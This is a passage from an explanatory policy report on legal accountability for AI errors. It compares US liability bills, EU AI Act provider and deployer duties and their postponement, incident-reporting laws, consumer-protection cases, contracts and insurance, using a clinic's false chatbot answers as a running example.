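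The law's practical effect is probably small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with that defence, and noted that ordinary negligence law already applied. One supporter of the bill, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that it would not make a victim's case easier to prove. Two business groups feared that it would exclude all evidence about the AI. The final text addresses that concern by allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The clinic could still blame the software firm, and the software firm could blame the AI company. The law prevents all three from blaming the chatbot, but does not resolve the dispute between developers and deployers.

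Two bills in the US Senate would go much further, in opposite directions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect model developers from lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and design specifications, and tell professionals about the model's known limitations. Reckless developers would lose the protection. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would instead treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Deployers would be liable like developers if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

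The RISE Act turns the argument for deployers' responsibility into law. That argument is fairly persuasive for errors that a professional can easily check, such as the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. It is less persuasive for plausible medical advice, which misled even doctors trained in evaluating AI output. The Act would also not help developers in the clinic's case, because the bot answered a visitor directly.

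Its best feature is the incentive to publish, since a detailed account of a model's failures would help protect the developer instead of serving as evidence against it. But a developer might also get that protection by publishing a 28,000-word document that no doctor reads. A better version would require developers to publish error rates for the tasks professionals use the model for. The AI LEAD Act gives developers a stronger reason to correct the errors, but it could also give deployers less reason to add their own checks.

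California has considered a compromise, SB 813, under which courts would presume that a company is not liable for harm from an AI system if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified the system. The bill was in a state Senate committee in June 2025. Its value would depend mainly on how strict the certifier was, since companies would probably prefer a lenient one.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

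Liability rules apply after someone has been harmed, while the EU's AI Act also sets duties in advance. Its most detailed duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants. If the clinic buys a program that ranks applicants for a nursing job, the vendor is the "provider" under the Act and the clinic is the "deployer".

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | At the clinic |
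|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and how to interpret outputs | The vendor reports how often the program ranks a qualified nurse too low |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | The manager can reject the ranking and see why an applicant scored badly |
| 26 | Deployer | Use according to the instructions, competent oversight, monitoring, and logs for at least six months | A trained manager reviews the rankings and tells applicants about the program |
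| 25 | Anyone who rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes a system in certain ways | The provider's duties | The clinic takes on these duties if it uses a general chatbot to rank applicants |

The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the amended text, requires roughly the detail that makes a disclosure useful to a deployer. A provider has to state how accurate the system was in tests and which circumstances could make it less accurate, so a general warning that it "may make mistakes" would not be enough.

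The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires providers to help the people who oversee a system stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise placing this duty only on the provider, because the bias occurs among the deployer's staff and its causes include their motivation and how their employer organises the work. Experience at Penda's clinics in Kenya supports this criticism, since staff resolved more of the tool's warnings after managers introduced coaching and feedback.

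Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the rule to be hard to enforce. To prove that a manager relied too heavily on the ranking, a regulator would need to know whom the manager should have hired, and there may be no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias. A regulator could also test the oversight by adding a few deliberately bad rankings and counting how many the manager rejects.

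Deployers also have substantial duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clinic that assigned it to a receptionist who could not overrule the system would probably break this rule. Deployers who have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

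### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without training a model. If the clinic asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, it has given the system a new, high-risk purpose. The clinic then counts as the provider under the European Commission's *Article 25*. The original provider must cooperate, share known limitations and failure modes, and give the clinic technical access for testing.

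That duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The exception is reasonable because a company should not have to support a use it has forbidden. But a company could also forbid high-risk uses in its terms, do nothing to prevent them and keep the customers who ignore the ban. Those customers would then have all the duties but little of the information they need to meet them.

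Another paragraph of the same article requires providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, on the information and help they will receive. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into questions for a company that builds a hiring system on someone else's model. The company is responsible for the finished system's compliance, but some of the answers depend on technical information that only the model developer has. Punzi and colleagues warn that missing information also makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system. Their simplified example shows which information could be missing, but not how often suppliers withhold it.

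### Later dates for high-risk systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

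Even then, the many systems already on the market will have to comply only after a significant change to their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the vendor of the hiring program sells one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. This gives companies a reason to leave an old model in place, even if a newer one makes fewer mistakes. The regulation does not settle whether replacing the model always counts as a significant change. It probably should in a hiring program, because a new model could alter every ranking.

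The clinic's website chatbot and a consultant's use of a chatbot to write a report are almost certainly not high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that only 5% to 15% of AI systems on the European market fall into that category. The duties that apply to ordinary chatbots are much lighter. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. The clinic's visitor could not have learned from such a notice whether the answer was true.

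The Act also originally required providers and deployers of every kind of AI system to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Omnibus now requires them only to take measures that support it, and adds that nobody has to guarantee a particular level. The change spares small firms some paperwork, but it weakens one of the few rules in the Act that apply to a consultancy whose staff copy false citations.

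### Incident reports, audits and inquiries

American states and regulators have some faster tools, but the shortest reporting deadlines apply to events far more serious than a false answer on a website.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What it involves | Would it reach a clinic's false credential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | No |
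| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large developers of such models | Independent audits every year | No |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Most businesses | Investigation of unfair or deceptive practices | Possibly, if the clinic were American |
| Contract | The companies that sign it | Whatever they agree | Yes |
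| Insurance exclusion | The policyholder | Refusal to cover certain AI losses | Yes, by leaving the clinic to pay |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Examples include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage in a single incident. If a million people each received a slightly wrong answer about their medicines, the errors would not clearly meet that definition. The narrow scope keeps the state from receiving too many reports of minor errors, but it means these laws provide almost no information about everyday hallucinations.

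Illinois's audits could be more useful to deployers if they checked how developers measure false answers. But they will more likely focus on whether large developers follow their own plans for preventing catastrophes, since the recent state laws require those plans.

Consumer-protection law covers ordinary errors because it doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of deaths. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The same year, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records, over the company's claim that the software made fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries. By the rule of three, the company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support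 that figure.

Both companies were deployers, and both cases concerned what they had promised. A company that makes no claims about accuracy is harder to accuse of deception, which gives companies another reason to say only that a product "may make mistakes". CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had since subpoenaed two model developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible violations of consumer-protection law. A subpoena only demands information, so it does not show that either company broke the law.

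### Contracts and insurance

Companies can change a contract in days. The clinic could require the software firm to test every new model before switching to it and to compensate for false statements about staff. The contract could also require the clinic to report the errors it finds, as NTIA recommends.

Companies can also use contracts to shift losses onto customers who have little power to refuse. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The Product Liability Directive forbids companies from using contracts to exclude liability for injuries, but it doesn't cover money that an agent loses.

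Insurers can influence deployers by declining to cover them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A clinic with such an exclusion in its policy might have to compensate an injured patient itself. Knowing this in advance could persuade the clinic to restrict its chatbot. But if the clinic didn't read its renewal letter, the patient might have a good claim against a clinic that couldn't pay.

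Insurance against AI errors would give deployers a more precise incentive. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that can pay out when a chatbot performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The insurer needs to know how often the chatbot was right at the start, so the deployer has to test it. But the policy would be of limited use to a clinic whose chatbot had been inaccurate from the beginning.

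### Users, models and laws by date

The claim that accountability can keep pace with deployment depends on which law one measures.

| Law | Proposed | Applies from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for uses such as hiring | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Product Liability Directive | September 2022 | December 2026 | 4 years 2 months |
| California's AB 316 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 11 months |
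| Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |

The two laws that passed quickly were much narrower in scope. AB 316 removes a single defence, and LegiList's *AB 316* records that the bill was enacted less than nine months after it was introduced. The Omnibus mostly amended an existing law, and a deadline was approaching. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 24 July as the date of publication, with entry into force three days later, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

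The Product Liability Directive took longer partly because national parliaments also had to act. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* shows that EU institutions signed it in October 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Chatbot use grew far more quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the Commission had proposed both of the slower laws and five years before the AI Act's rules for hiring systems will apply. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products.

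Models also change faster than laws. Artificial Analysis published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. At that rate, a firm that always used OpenAI's newest model would have about six more to test before December 2027. An annual audit could describe a model that most customers had stopped using.

However, a law does not have to change with every model. The rule about automation bias was in the Commission's draft of April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and it describes over-reliance on chatbots well. A duty to test a system and report its accuracy applies equally to old and new models. The AI Act has been delayed mainly because the standards and authorities needed to enforce it were not ready, so rewriting the law more often would not have prevented the delay and might have lengthened it.

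Reporting deadlines have a different weakness, which is that they usually start only when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI took two months to notice the Medicare break-in and then nearly four weeks to notify the Australian authorities. A deadline of 15 days or 72 hours could have shortened only the second delay. The California and New York laws would probably not have helped even with that, since the known effects were much less serious than those that must be reported, and the reports go to state authorities, not to the owner of a hacked website. Deployers that want early warning of such incidents need to require it in their contracts, and developers need monitoring that detects incidents sooner.

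### Whether existing liability law is enough

The best argument that accountability already keeps pace with deployment is that older laws, such as negligence and consumer-protection rules, apply to a new chatbot from the day it appears. The Hamm court ruled on a clinic's false answers 13 months after they occurred, and the Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims less than four months after the first complaint, and neither court needed an AI statute. DLA Piper had found no similar American decision about a company's chatbot by June 2026, but noted that many related lawsuits were under way.

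Liability can also prevent harm before anyone sues. The California committee argues that companies facing possible lawsuits have a financial reason to test and monitor their systems. General rules let each company choose the cheapest precaution, while a detailed statute might require a clinic and a bank to fill in the same forms.

The main objection is that the incentive works only if enough victims sue. Suppose the clinic's bot gives 30 visitors a year a false qualification, and they lose an average of 500 euros each, or 15,000 euros in total. If only one in 50 recovers the loss, the clinic can expect to pay about 300 euros a year. A filter that costs 1,000 euros would then look like a waste of money to the clinic, although it could prevent most of the harm.

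Many people with small losses will not sue, because a lawyer would cost more than they could win. Others will never learn that the answer was false. For severe harms, compensation may come too late to help much. A report from the Center for New American Security, quoted by the California committee, argues that waiting for concrete harm before regulating the most advanced systems would almost certainly mean acting too late. That argument is stronger for a catastrophe than for false credentials, where courts and companies can learn from early cases while the damage is still limited.

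Public bodies and associations can fill part of the gap. In the Hamm case, a consumer association sued without having to find an injured patient, and a regulator can act on a pattern of losses too small to justify individual lawsuits. But they also need to find out about the false answers. The AI Act's duty to keep logs for six months would help, but it covers only high-risk systems. A similar duty for customer-service chatbots, together with a monthly check of a random sample, would take perhaps an hour of a manager's time at a small clinic and could reveal errors that no visitor had recognised.
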